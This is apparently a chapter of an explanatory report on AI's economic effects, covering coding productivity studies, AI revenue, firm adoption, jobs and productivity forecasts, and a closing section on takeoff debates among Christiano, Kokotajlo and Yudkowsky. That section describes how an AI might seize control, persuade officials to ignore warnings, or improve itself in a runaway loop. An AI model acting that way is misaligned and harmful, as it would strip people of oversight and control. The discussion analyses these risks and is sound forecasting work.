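Merged code still isn't a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the effect of AI tools beyond merged code, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools, and compared how the two developers' output changed.

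They looked at three generations of tools. The first suggests code as the developer types, the second works alongside the developer, and the third carries out a task on its own and returns the result. The first raised commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. Adding the second brought the rise to 140%, and adding the third brought it to 180%. The table shows that the combined effect of all three shrinks as the measure gets closer to finished software.

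| Measure | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers with AI wrote 17 times as much code and issued 30% more releases (numbered versions of a project for people to use). Lines of code are a poor measure of output because AI can write ten lines where a person would write three.

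This wasn't a randomised trial either, and developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule that out by comparing adopters with developers who were equally active at the time and by running the same test on coding tools without AI. Such a bias could explain the pattern only if it affected lines of code far more than releases.

They describe the pattern with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort at the next stage. As an illustration, suppose that code X and human effort H both start at 1 and count equally towards a stage's output Y:

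Y = (½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If AI doubles the code and people's effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. With an unlimited supply of code, it rises by only 26%.

### Where the gains go

A simpler calculation shows why faster coding has a limited effect on a whole project. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, four of them spent coding, and AI makes coding ten times faster. The coding now takes 0.4 weeks and everything else still takes six, so the total is 6.4 weeks. That is 36% less time, and the project runs about 1.6 times faster. In general, if coding is a fraction f of the work and becomes s times faster, then

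overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Even if coding took no time, the project would still need six weeks and run only 1.67 times faster. Making coding ten times faster achieves most of that gain, so making it a hundred times faster would add little more unless AI also sped up the other six weeks of work.

The other work can also grow. If code review takes two of those six weeks and AI doubles the amount of reviewing, the project takes 8.4 weeks and the speed-up falls to 1.2.

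Review became a bottleneck at the company that He and colleagues studied. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. AI reviewers were soon checking more of the code than people did. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, 79% of the merged pull requests that people made with AI had no review or comment from anyone else.

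Less human review may save time without harm, or it may let through faults that developers have to fix later. At the company in He and colleagues' study, the share of changes that developers had to undo didn't rise. But that measure misses many faults, and *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, cites less reassuring data from the analytics company Faros. Among 22,000 developers, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than individual output.

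Unclear requirements take up time before anyone writes code. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a definite test of success, while a real request may be vague or contradict what another customer wants. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for "messiness", such as a lack of clear feedback or a situation that changes during the work, and agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But performance on messy tasks was improving about as fast as on less messy ones, so this obstacle may shrink. Deciding what to build is harder to hand over to an agent, because the developer often has to learn what is wanted from people who aren't sure themselves.

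More code also means more to maintain. At the company in He and colleagues' study, AI raised the number of bug fixes 2.6-fold and the number of new features 2.1-fold. The records don't show whether the extra fixes were for old faults or for new ones in AI-written code. If they were mostly for new ones, part of the doubled output was repair work that AI had created.

The last loss comes from a lack of demand. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four marketplaces. Since mid-2025, the number has risen sharply in the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store, risen less on Google Play, and changed little on SourceForge. But use of new apps, measured by ratings or downloads in the first three months, did not increase in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users.

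The extra apps may be worse, or good ones may need more than three months to find an audience, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. People also have limited time for new apps, however cheap they are to make. But the marketplaces don't include software that companies write for their own use, and a program that saves an accounts department a day a week is valuable even if only a dozen people use it.

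## Forecasting revenue, adoption and economic growth

App-store rankings don't capture the time an accounts department saves by using AI, but if enough departments save a day a week, the figures for the whole economy should change. Forecasters look for that change in AI companies' revenue, the share of firms using AI, jobs and wages, and productivity. So far, revenue has grown very fast, but an effect on national productivity is still hard to find.

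### What AI companies earn

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so its revenue figures come from a prospectus filed with the US financial regulator. *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports $11.56 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion for the third. Quarterly figures in a prospectus are normally unaudited.

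Anthropic's "run rate" was about $81 billion on 31 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A run rate scales the sales of a recent short period up to a full year, so it measures the current pace of sales rather than money the company has already received.

OpenAI is still private, and its figures are less certain. An anonymous source told Bloomberg that OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly 50% more than in the second (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged for two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). The company's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections.

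An earlier figure for OpenAI was about $70 billion. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) attributes part of the drop to an accounting change. OpenAI and Anthropic have also counted revenue differently from each other. For example, if a customer buys $100 of AI through a cloud company that keeps $20, one developer might report $100 and the other $80. Comparisons and totals of their revenue are therefore rough.

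Extrapolating this revenue is risky even one quarter ahead. Anthropic's sales grew by about 145% in the second quarter of 2026. A forecaster who extended that rate would have predicted $28 billion for the third quarter, which was $11 billion too high. A year of growth at the second-quarter rate would multiply revenue by 36, while a year at the third-quarter rate would multiply it by less than five. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) reports that 13 professional analysts' revenue forecasts for 2027 also vary widely, from $105 billion to $154 billion. Their consensus of $126.9 billion is about 2.3 times what they expect for 2026.

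The same problem affects the question of when AI revenue will pass $1 trillion a year. Anthropic's October figure and OpenAI's November figure add up to $131 billion, and some growth at Anthropic during November would bring the total to about $135 billion. If revenue multiplies by g every year, the time to reach $1 trillion is

t = ln(1,000/135) / ln(g)

This gives 1.8 years if revenue triples annually and 4.9 years if it grows 50% a year. Both rates are slower than Anthropic's growth in its weakest quarter of 2026 so far, yet the dates are three years apart.

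Revenue leaves out whatever value users get beyond the price. A lawyer who pays $20 a month and saves $300 worth of time adds only $20 to revenue. Most users pay nothing. ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers in the third quarter, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

Falling prices make revenue understate the value of language models even more. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* (2026), the research firm Morningstar estimates that the price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents. At the new price, customers have to buy 34 times as much to produce the same revenue.

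Revenue can also overstate usefulness. A firm that buys AI and gets nothing from it still adds to total revenue. If a software company resells Anthropic's model, both companies record revenue from it. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, so it spent about $21 billion to earn $10 billion. Some customers might not pay a price that covered the full cost.

### How many firms use AI

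The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they use AI. The share that said yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). If the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, a majority of firms would be using AI in a little under five years.

Adoption rose more slowly than Anthropic's revenue, partly because a firm counts as a user whether one employee occasionally asks a chatbot for help or agents write most of its software. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending around nine times as much as a year earlier. Much of the revenue growth came from firms that the survey might already have counted.

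A count of firms also gives a family bakery the same weight as a bank with 100,000 staff, and managers don't always know what their employees do. According to Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026), one executive complained to Anthropic's economists that staff were walking their dogs in the ten hours a week they saved.

Using AI does not guarantee a benefit. Nick Bloom, a Stanford economist who advises the freelance marketplace Upwork, and his colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives. He says in an Upwork press release (2026) that most reported little measurable impact from AI so far.

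### Jobs and wages

In 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment as high as 20% within five years. The economist Garicano points out in *Take the 'messy' job. It will pay off* that the rate is now 4.1%, half a point above its level when ChatGPT came out. Amodei's forecast runs to 2030, but unemployment would have to rise by almost 16 points to reach his upper figure of 20%.

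If an employer stopped hiring and let its workforce shrink as people left, the unemployment rate wouldn't rise unless the people it would have hired couldn't find other work. Anthropic's economists found this pattern in 66 interviews at 58 American companies. Two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring fewer people than they would without AI. Only two had laid someone off because automation eliminated their whole role. Ten had hired people because of AI, mostly to introduce and support it. The sample isn't representative, since all the companies were Anthropic customers and the economists didn't choose them at random.

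An OECD study is also reassuring about layoffs. Among firms that had adopted AI, 39% had added staff in the past year and 11% had cut them, compared with 12% of firms without AI, the Russian trade site Sostav reports in *ИИ пока не приводит к массовым увольнениям* ("AI isn't yet leading to mass layoffs"). AI may not explain the hiring, since growing firms may be quicker to buy new technology. Nearly half of the firms that had cut staff because of AI said young employees were hit harder than experienced ones.

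The best-known evidence on young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford. The paper used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to compare occupations that AI could affect a lot with those it could affect little. In an August 2026 update, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19% below that of their peers. The update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", so Brynjolfsson and his coauthors are not claiming that AI has reduced employment overall.

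The Stanford team compared workers within the same firm, which controls for anything that affects all of a firm's staff equally, such as a bad year for sales. This comparison doesn't control for a shock to one kind of junior job across many firms. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, which would have hurt young programmers even without AI.

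A January 2026 working paper supports this alternative. According to *Рынок труда отреагировал на ИИ ещё до запуска ChatGPT* (2026), the paper found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, most of a year before ChatGPT's release. Starting with the class of 2021, graduates also entered those occupations less often. After the release, graduates whose courses overlapped more with what AI can do found their first jobs faster and earned more in them.

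The working paper shows that AI can't have started the decline, though the researchers acknowledge that AI may have prolonged or deepened it. Part of their evidence is poorly suited to the question because it comes from unemployment insurance, which new graduates with little work history often can't claim. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys to Danish administrative records and ruled out average effects on earnings or hours of more than a percent or two. Their data end in 2024, before AI agents were very useful. All of these results are consistent with AI having a modest effect on entry-level hiring, on top of a slump that began earlier.

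### Freelance work

If AI can replace paid work, the effect should appear early in freelance markets, because a client can stop placing orders without having to dismiss anyone or leave a post empty, as an employer would.

Early studies differed widely on how much freelance work declined. In the months after ChatGPT's release, freelance writers on Upwork got 2% fewer jobs and earned 5.2% less a month, according to TheWrap's *Study Finds ChatGPT Drives Down Freelance Work, Pay*. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes a study of 1.4 million listings, ending in July 2023, in which postings for work that AI could easily do fell by 21% relative to postings for manual work. The two figures needn't match, because the first study counted jobs that writers got and the second counted advertisements.

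More recent figures suggest that beginners and small jobs are worst affected. Entry-level postings on Upwork fell 29.3% in the first half of 2026, against 19.1% for the whole market, according to third-party counts in the Chinese business outlet Huxiu's *AI冲击自由职业小额合同* ("AI hits small freelance contracts"). Upwork itself has said AI is reducing contracts of $500 or less. The posting counts are raw, so part of the fall may come from the economy or from clients moving to other websites.

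Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, asked whether clients still choose freelancers for the same reasons. They followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They used a statistical model to predict how many contracts each freelancer would win, based on their hourly rate and the skills, education, experience and client reviews in their profile. They then measured how much each kind of information contributed to the predictions, and compared how those contributions changed after ChatGPT's release in categories of work more and less exposed to AI.

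In the most exposed categories, the importance of skills and reputation fell by about 7.8% relative to an unexposed category, while the importance of price rose by about 1.1%. The effects were still growing at the end of the period. Demand also moved towards cheaper freelancers. One would expect these changes if AI lets cheap beginners produce much the same work as expensive experts, so that clients stop paying more for expertise.

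The shifts are small, though, and the data are incomplete. Siddiq and Zhang saw each profile only as of March 2026 and missed anyone who had closed their account by then. They also included only people who had won a contract in 2022, so their results don't apply to newcomers, who seem to have lost the most work.

Some freelance work is growing. In Upwork's own data, the number of new contracts for AI-assisted creative production rose by 90% in a year while earnings per contract fell by 13%, so total earnings from this work rose by about 65% (1.90 × 0.87 = 1.65). The November 2026 study by OpenAI and Upwork, which found larger budgets for AI-related projects, also found that clients now request AI in more kinds of work and combine tasks in new ways. Both companies have a commercial interest in good news about AI and freelancing, but a count of lost translation jobs would miss the new work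 entirely.

### Productivity and Acemoglu's calculation

Productivity is the broadest of the four measures, because it should eventually include gains that never appear in revenue or headcount, but it is also the noisiest. US output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures published in January 2026, but was only 1.9% higher than a year earlier. Economists will not be able to detect an AI contribution of a tenth of a percentage point a year in such data, and they may need several years to be sure of even a full point.

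Official productivity data also leave out free services and many improvements in quality. Measured productivity can even fall when a new technology arrives, because the hours staff spend reorganising their work count as labour immediately, while the benefits come later.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, avoided waiting for the data by building a forecast from smaller studies. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimates how much AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He used a standard result: when a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the gain to the whole economy is approximately those tasks' share of output times the average cost saving. His inputs were:

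1. AI can substantially affect about 20% of work, weighted by what it pays.
2. Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that work within ten years. This makes 4.6% of output.
3. In those tasks, AI saves 27% of labour costs, the average from an experiment with writers and a study of customer service. Labour is a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving is about 14.4%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66% more productivity after ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the early studies involved tasks that are easy to learn and check.

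This forecast is useful because readers can replace any input they disagree with:

| Change to the inputs | Output affected | Cost saving | Gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| AI affects 50% of work | 11.5% | 14.4% | 1.7% |
| AI saves 80% of labour costs | 4.6% | 43% | 2.0% |
| All the affected work is profitable to automate | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% |
| All three changes | 50% | 43% | 21% |

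No single change gets the gain above 3%. All three together raise it more than thirtyfold, to around 2% a year, because the inputs multiply. (The formula is only reliable for small savings, so the last row is a rough guide.)

The weakest input to Acemoglu's forecast is the 23% share of AI-exposed tasks that he assumed would be profitable to automate. He took it from a study of computer vision, where a firm might have to build and maintain its own system to inspect a product. Applying an existing language model to a new task costs far less. His estimate of time savings also came from tools that suggested text to a person, before agents could complete long tasks.

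His calculation leaves out new products and any speedup in science, both of which could matter more than cheaper office work. But lower costs on individual tasks may not lead to more finished output, as the studies of software developers show.

### Estimates ten times higher

In *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula but read the evidence on its inputs differently. They assumed that AI will affect more work, that firms will find it profitable to hand more of that work to AI, and that the savings will be larger. Their median estimate is that AI will add 0.68 percentage points a year to productivity growth, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. Their range runs from 0.07, which is essentially his forecast, to 1.24.

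They also estimated that AI would add 0.8 to 1.3 points a year if it follows the pattern of electricity in the 1920s or computers around 2000. This method assumes that AI is comparable to those technologies, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The company had its model Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. These estimates averaged about 90 minutes, and Claude estimated that AI cut the time by around 80%. Anthropic then assumed that the whole economy would adopt current models for all tasks of these kinds over ten years.

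Anthropic's estimate is higher than Acemoglu's partly because it measures output per worker, which includes the effect of the extra equipment that firms buy as they become more productive. With labour at 60% of costs, 1.8 points corresponds to about 1.1 points of total factor productivity, which is still around 16 times Acemoglu's figure. Most of the remaining gap arises because Anthropic assumes savings of 80% instead of 27% and assumes that every firm adopts AI.

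The 80% is hard to trust because Claude estimated its own usefulness from the conversations alone, without seeing how long people later spent checking and correcting the results. Even the developers in METR's first trial, who had done the work themselves, misjudged AI's effect on their time. When Anthropic later allowed for tasks that Claude got wrong, its estimate of added productivity growth fell to roughly one percentage point a year. But that estimate also assumed that AI would stop improving in 2025, and AI has continued to improve.

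AI revenue is a rough early check on Acemoglu's estimate of 0.66%. In a $30 trillion economy, that is a gain of about $200 billion a year by 2034, after subtracting the cost of the AI. If AI revenue reached $1 trillion and buyers saved $1.20 for every dollar they spent, they would already gain $200 billion net, though some of it would be outside the United States. Anyone who accepts the 0.66% estimate and expects $1 trillion of revenue before 2030 must also expect buyers to get back little more than they pay.

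### The case for very fast growth

All of these forecasts treat AI as a tool that makes part of the existing economy cheaper. GATE, a model that Epoch AI released in 2025, asks what happens if AI eventually does every task and the proceeds pay for more AI. It works as a loop:

1. Companies spend money on chips and research. More chips and better software both increase "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently programs use it.
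2. Each tenfold increase in effective compute automates a further share of the economy's tasks. At about 10^36 operations, the default setting, AI can do all of them.
3. Automation raises output.
4. People invest part of the additional output in more chips, factories and research, and the loop starts again.

Growth can become very fast because AI removes the shortage of workers. In today's economy, doubling the number of machines doesn't double output, since there aren't enough people to run them. Suppose that machines run themselves, that $100 of them produce $50 of output a year, and that owners reinvest half. The owners add $25 of new machines and lose perhaps $10 to wear, so the economy grows by 15% a year and doubles in five years. If the price of machines halves, the same $25 buys twice as many, and growth rises to 40%.

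In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 interview *How Close Are We to AGI?*, Epoch's Ege Erdil said that GATE's default settings give full automation in 10 to 15 years, with large economic effects after only three or four. He warned against overselling GATE, which he doesn't regard as a predictive model, but he values it for exposing inconsistent beliefs. Someone might hold moderate-sounding views about investment, chip production and software progress without noticing that together they imply very early automation.

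The results depend on a few inputs that nobody knows well. Erdil thinks full automation might take as many as 10^40 operations, 10,000 times the default. If software improved about threefold a year and nothing else improved, the difference would add more than eight years. The rate of software progress is also uncertain, because researchers have measured it mainly in language and vision. Chess programs also improved steadily in the 1990s, but that progress had little to do with general intelligence.

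Another important input is how well automated tasks can substitute for the tasks people still do. Demirer and colleagues found that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. If the same is true in the rest of the economy, automating half of all tasks would produce too little extra output to drive the loop, and growth would not become rapid until almost all tasks were automated.

Current revenue is also tiny by GATE's standards. Erdil said that OpenAI's forecast at the time, $100 billion a year by 2029, was nowhere near enough to make the loop strong. OpenAI and Anthropic together have already passed $100 billion a year, but that is only about 0.1% of the world's output.

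### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the limiting factor is how quickly people and institutions can change. A better model has to become a product, people have to start using it, and organisations then have to rebuild their work around it. Each step takes time, and the last can take decades. They expect AI to be as important as electricity and to spread at a comparable pace.

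Electricity is their main example. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a long shaft under the ceiling. Belts ran from the shaft to every machine, so the machines had to stand in rows beneath it, and those that needed the most power stood closest to the engine. Many of the first factories to buy electric motors replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shaft and belts. They saved some fuel but otherwise worked much as before.

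The large gains came when owners gave every machine its own small motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use light single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. This required new factories, retrained workers and managers who understood the possibilities. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories in 1900, and manufacturing productivity didn't boom until the 1920s.

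Anthropic's interviews describe a modern version of this story. The companies that gained most had reorganised their work around AI, for example by having developers help design products and talk to customers. In other companies, automation ordered by management often stalled because it needed the knowledge of the employees it would replace, and one interviewee compared helping to build such a system to digging your own grave.

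### How each side answers the other

Believers in fast growth reply that AI can speed up its own adoption, whereas an electric motor couldn't help anyone redesign a factory. AI can write the code that connects it to a company's old systems, train the staff and draft the new procedures. Companies can also use it over the internet, without replacing their buildings. If established firms are slow to adopt it, new ones can take their customers. Six AI-based start-ups told Anthropic's economists that they would need, on average, four times as many employees without AI.

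Narayanan and Kapoor respond that people can get access to a technology quickly without using it much. Hundreds of millions of people tried chatbots within a year or two, but in early surveys chatbot use made up only a few percent of all working hours. A start-up can write software with a quarter of the usual staff, but a new hospital or bank still needs licences, buildings and the public's trust. In high-stakes fields, regulators and customers also want evidence of safety, which takes time to collect however capable the system is.

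GATE's supporters can accept much of this for the next few years, since their model's forecasts depend on AI that can handle its own adoption as well as the task. Erdil himself mentions that chip factories and power stations may take a fixed time to build. He also expects spending on computing to reach its limits around 2030, after which progress would slow unless AI had already begun to grow the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the history of technologies, such as electrification, that never came close to replacing human judgement. That history would be a poor guide if AI could run a whole company.

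The evidence from 2026 fits slow diffusion better. Adoption is rising by half a percentage point a month, most executives see little effect, and unemployment is near 4%. But the blogger andreinfante uses an imaginary translation firm in *When will AI transform the economy?* to show that the early years of a much faster change could look the same.

A human translator charges a firm $18,000 to translate a book of 5,000 sentences. A machine translates the book for almost nothing, but the firm then pays a person $6,000 to check the translation, plus the usual rate to redo each wrong sentence. The firm can also publish the machine's version unchecked, but it then loses $50 of future business for each mistake.

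| Sentences the machine gets right | Human only | Machine with checking | Machine only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $18,000 | $18,600 | $175,000 |
| 50% | $18,000 | $15,000 | $125,000 |
| 90% | $18,000 | $7,800 | $25,000 |
| 97% | $18,000 | $6,540 | $7,500 |
| 98% | $18,000 | $6,360 | $5,000 |

Below about 33% accuracy, the machine is useless to the firm. From there to 97%, it brings steady savings, but the firm still pays people to work on every book. If cheaper translation attracts enough new customers, the firm may hire more translators. Between 97% and 98%, using the machine alone becomes the cheapest option, and the human work on each book drops from more than 100 hours to none. A forecast that extrapolated from employment at accuracies up to 97% would miss this drop.

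In real work, some sentences are harder than others, a mistake in a contract does more harm than one in a travel guide, and the last few points of accuracy may take longer to gain than all the earlier ones. Waymo's self-driving cars were completing demonstration routes in 2010, but the company needed more than a decade to remove the safety driver. Tasks would also reach the switch at different times, so national statistics would show a more gradual change than any one firm goes through.

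## Why useful AI and dangerous AI may arrive in either order

National statistics can miss the early years of a fast change, so they may give little warning of danger. Between 2018 and 2021, AI safety researchers argued about how much warning to expect. Some thought AI would transform the economy years before it could cause an existential catastrophe, while others thought a catastrophe could come first.

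"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. Those definitions give a length of time but don't specify what to measure.

### Christiano's doubling test

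Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, suggested measuring economic output. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year, and over some eight-year period before it first doubled in two years.

| Time for output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years (roughly the recent pace) | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
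| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Christiano called this a slow takeoff, but by Bostrom's definition it would be moderate. It would feel fast to anyone living through it, because the economy would grow as much in four years as it now does in 23.

A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so he argued that somebody will build a slightly worse version of any extremely powerful AI first. He thought that version would already affect growth and military power almost as much. Investors also have a reason to fund it. If a developer can raise enough money to train a system that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could probably have raised half as much to train one that could transform it but not take it over, and earned huge profits in the meantime.

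The best-known counterexample is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Their brains are similar, but only humans build power stations. If a slightly worse AI resembled a chimpanzee, it would be nearly useless, and there would be no economic warning before the better AI arrived. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers try to make every system as useful as they can. He conceded that nuclear weapons were a big exception to the usual pattern of gradual improvement, and in a later discussion he put the chance of a gradual takeoff at about 70%.

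Even if he is right about the technology, world output may be a poor measure of it. Suppose people spend $100 on a basket of goods, and AI makes half of the basket ten times cheaper to produce. The basket then costs $55. If AI makes that half 10,000 times cheaper instead, the basket costs just over $50. Output measured in baskets rises by 82% with the weaker AI and by almost 100% with the stronger one, even though the stronger AI makes half of the basket a thousand times cheaper than the weaker one does.

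### Kokotajlo's point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, thought economic growth was the wrong thing to watch. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that forecasters should instead focus on the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That point could come without a dramatic event, for example on the day a developer finishes training a dangerous system, or over a long period in which people gradually lose influence.

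His main argument is that some AI abilities will speed up growth after a delay, and some, perhaps different ones, will bring about a point of no return after a delay of their own. The two dates will be close together only if the abilities arrive together and the delays are similar. For example, suppose a system able to do most jobs appears in 2030, but firms need six years to reorganise around it. A system able to seize control appears in 2033 and needs one year to do so. The point of no return then comes in 2034 and the economic boom in 2036, even though the useful system came first.

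Kokotajlo described several ways dangerous AI could arrive before economically useful AI. An AI might become good at politics or war before it could run a factory. It might only need to persuade officials to keep ignoring the few people who warn about it, which is much easier than rebuilding the world economy. States in a cold war might keep their best systems off the market. AI-written persuasion might damage public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on safety measures.

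Price could also make useful AI and dangerous AI arrive at different times. One of his imaginary systems thinks at a human level but costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. Running it around the clock at human speed would cost about $88 million a year. No firm would use it to answer customers, but a government or a political faction with rich supporters could easily afford it.

Kokotajlo also offered a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and he thinks it was already too late for anyone else to change that easily. Yet world output still seemed to be on its old trend, and growth didn't pick up much until about 1850. In the comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a reader objected that annual growth of 0.14% was already high by historical standards. Kokotajlo answered that he had picked 1700 because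 growth first seemed to be taking off then, and the point of no return had already passed. At 0.14% a year, output takes about 500 years to double, so that growth would have been a very faint warning. He agreed that the analogy is far from perfect and advised against relying on it heavily.

According to Kokotajlo's later account, Christiano disagreed, replying that AI products take far less time to develop than earlier products did. Christiano's view was that firms could therefore deploy a powerful system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a much better one existed. This argument is good for software, which reaches customers over the internet, but weaker for medicines or power stations. Kokotajlo still thought the point of no return would probably come first, though he had always allowed that it might come years after growth accelerates.

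### Yudkowsky on regulation and thresholds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), went further than Kokotajlo. He debated takeoff with Christiano in an online chat on 14 September 2021 (*MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*). Yudkowsky mainly expected the economy to keep growing at about its usual rate until a very powerful AI suddenly killed everyone.

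He thought regulation and institutional habits would hold growth back until then. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining time is spent getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designs one in an hour would save almost no time. Perfect machine translation wouldn't remove legal barriers to trade and migration. A company might have a true self-driving car and still be waiting for approval when the world ended. If he is right, only an AI powerful enough to get around the rules could greatly increase growth, and such an AI would already be dangerous.

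Christiano answered that factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment all had room to grow, and that at least one country would probably build them. He also thought AI could earn a few hundred billion dollars a year just by taking over existing spending on technology research.

Yudkowsky's other argument was that small improvements can have sudden effects when a process feeds on itself. In a nuclear reactor, each splitting atom can cause others to split. If 1,000 splitting atoms cause 999 more to split, the reaction dies away, but if they cause 1,001, it keeps growing. AI that improves AI might work in the same way. As a simple model, suppose each unit of progress makes r further units possible. If r is less than 1, one initial unit eventually leads to

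1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

units in total. That is 2 units when r is 0.5, 10 when r is 0.9, and 1,000 when r is 0.999. Once r reaches 1, the total has no limit. A developer who raises r from 0.999 to 1.001 has made a tiny technical improvement with an enormous effect.

Christiano expected AI to speed up its own development. At some point it would double the speed of AI research as a whole, then perhaps double it again after six months, and again after three. But he thought that before anyone built a system capable of runaway self-improvement in a day, somebody would have built one that could do it in a month, and the slower system would have started the process first. People would get some warning, though it might be only a year or so.

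Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a bet because their views differed most about events just before the end of the world. Christiano guessed that Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, would start at less than $10 million a year in value and then double annually. From 2021, that gives at most $320 million in 2026, which was far too low for coding models in general. By then, the company that doubled its output of code, with only about 800 developers, was spending about $8 million a year on a single coding tool. Yudkowsky gave no figure, so his view is harder to check.

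Total AI revenue allows a rough test of gradual against sudden takeoff. Suppose someone who believes in a sudden takeoff expects general AI systems to earn between $10 million and $10 trillion a year before it happens, with each tenfold step equally likely. OpenAI and Anthropic together now earn over $100 billion a year, four of the six steps up that range, and this person gave a two-thirds chance that takeoff would happen before revenue got that high. Someone who started with even odds would now favour a gradual takeoff by three to one. The test is weakened because a person can believe in a sudden takeoff without predicting any particular revenue before it, just as a physicist can believe that energy is conserved without being able to predict from that how quickly a given atom will decay.

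### Unreleased models and narrow skills

One reason danger could come first is that a laboratory can use a model internally before selling it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports an estimate that Anthropic's recent progress has been about 1.7 times its earlier pace, or about 1.9 times when the latest internal models are included. The economy can respond only to the older models that customers have.

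Competition limits this delay, because a company that holds back a useful model loses sales to its rivals. A six-month delay is also short compared with the years firms take to adopt new technology. But if research is twice as fast, six months of secrecy hides what used to be a year's progress. With internal use, AI can therefore become dangerous months before it is sold, though research would have to be much faster for those months to be decisive.

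A dangerous skill can also be narrow, like that of the hypothetical Heron when trained only to break into computers. Two recent models show how unevenly skills can improve. On a test based on software flaws from the summer of 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0%, up from 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI. On OpenAI's internal design tasks, Astra scored 50.0%, barely more than Sol's 47.4%. A forecaster who followed only the design scores would have missed the jump in hacking skill. The results show that we can infer little about progress in one skill from progress in the other, but not that hacking is generally easier than design, because OpenAI chose the tests and they differ in difficulty.

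This is a better argument for early harm than for early extinction. A model that is very good at breaking into computers could help to steal money or shut down a hospital. It would need other abilities as well to end humanity or take permanent control, and the more abilities a catastrophe requires, the more the system would resemble one that could do most jobs.

### Retries and reliability

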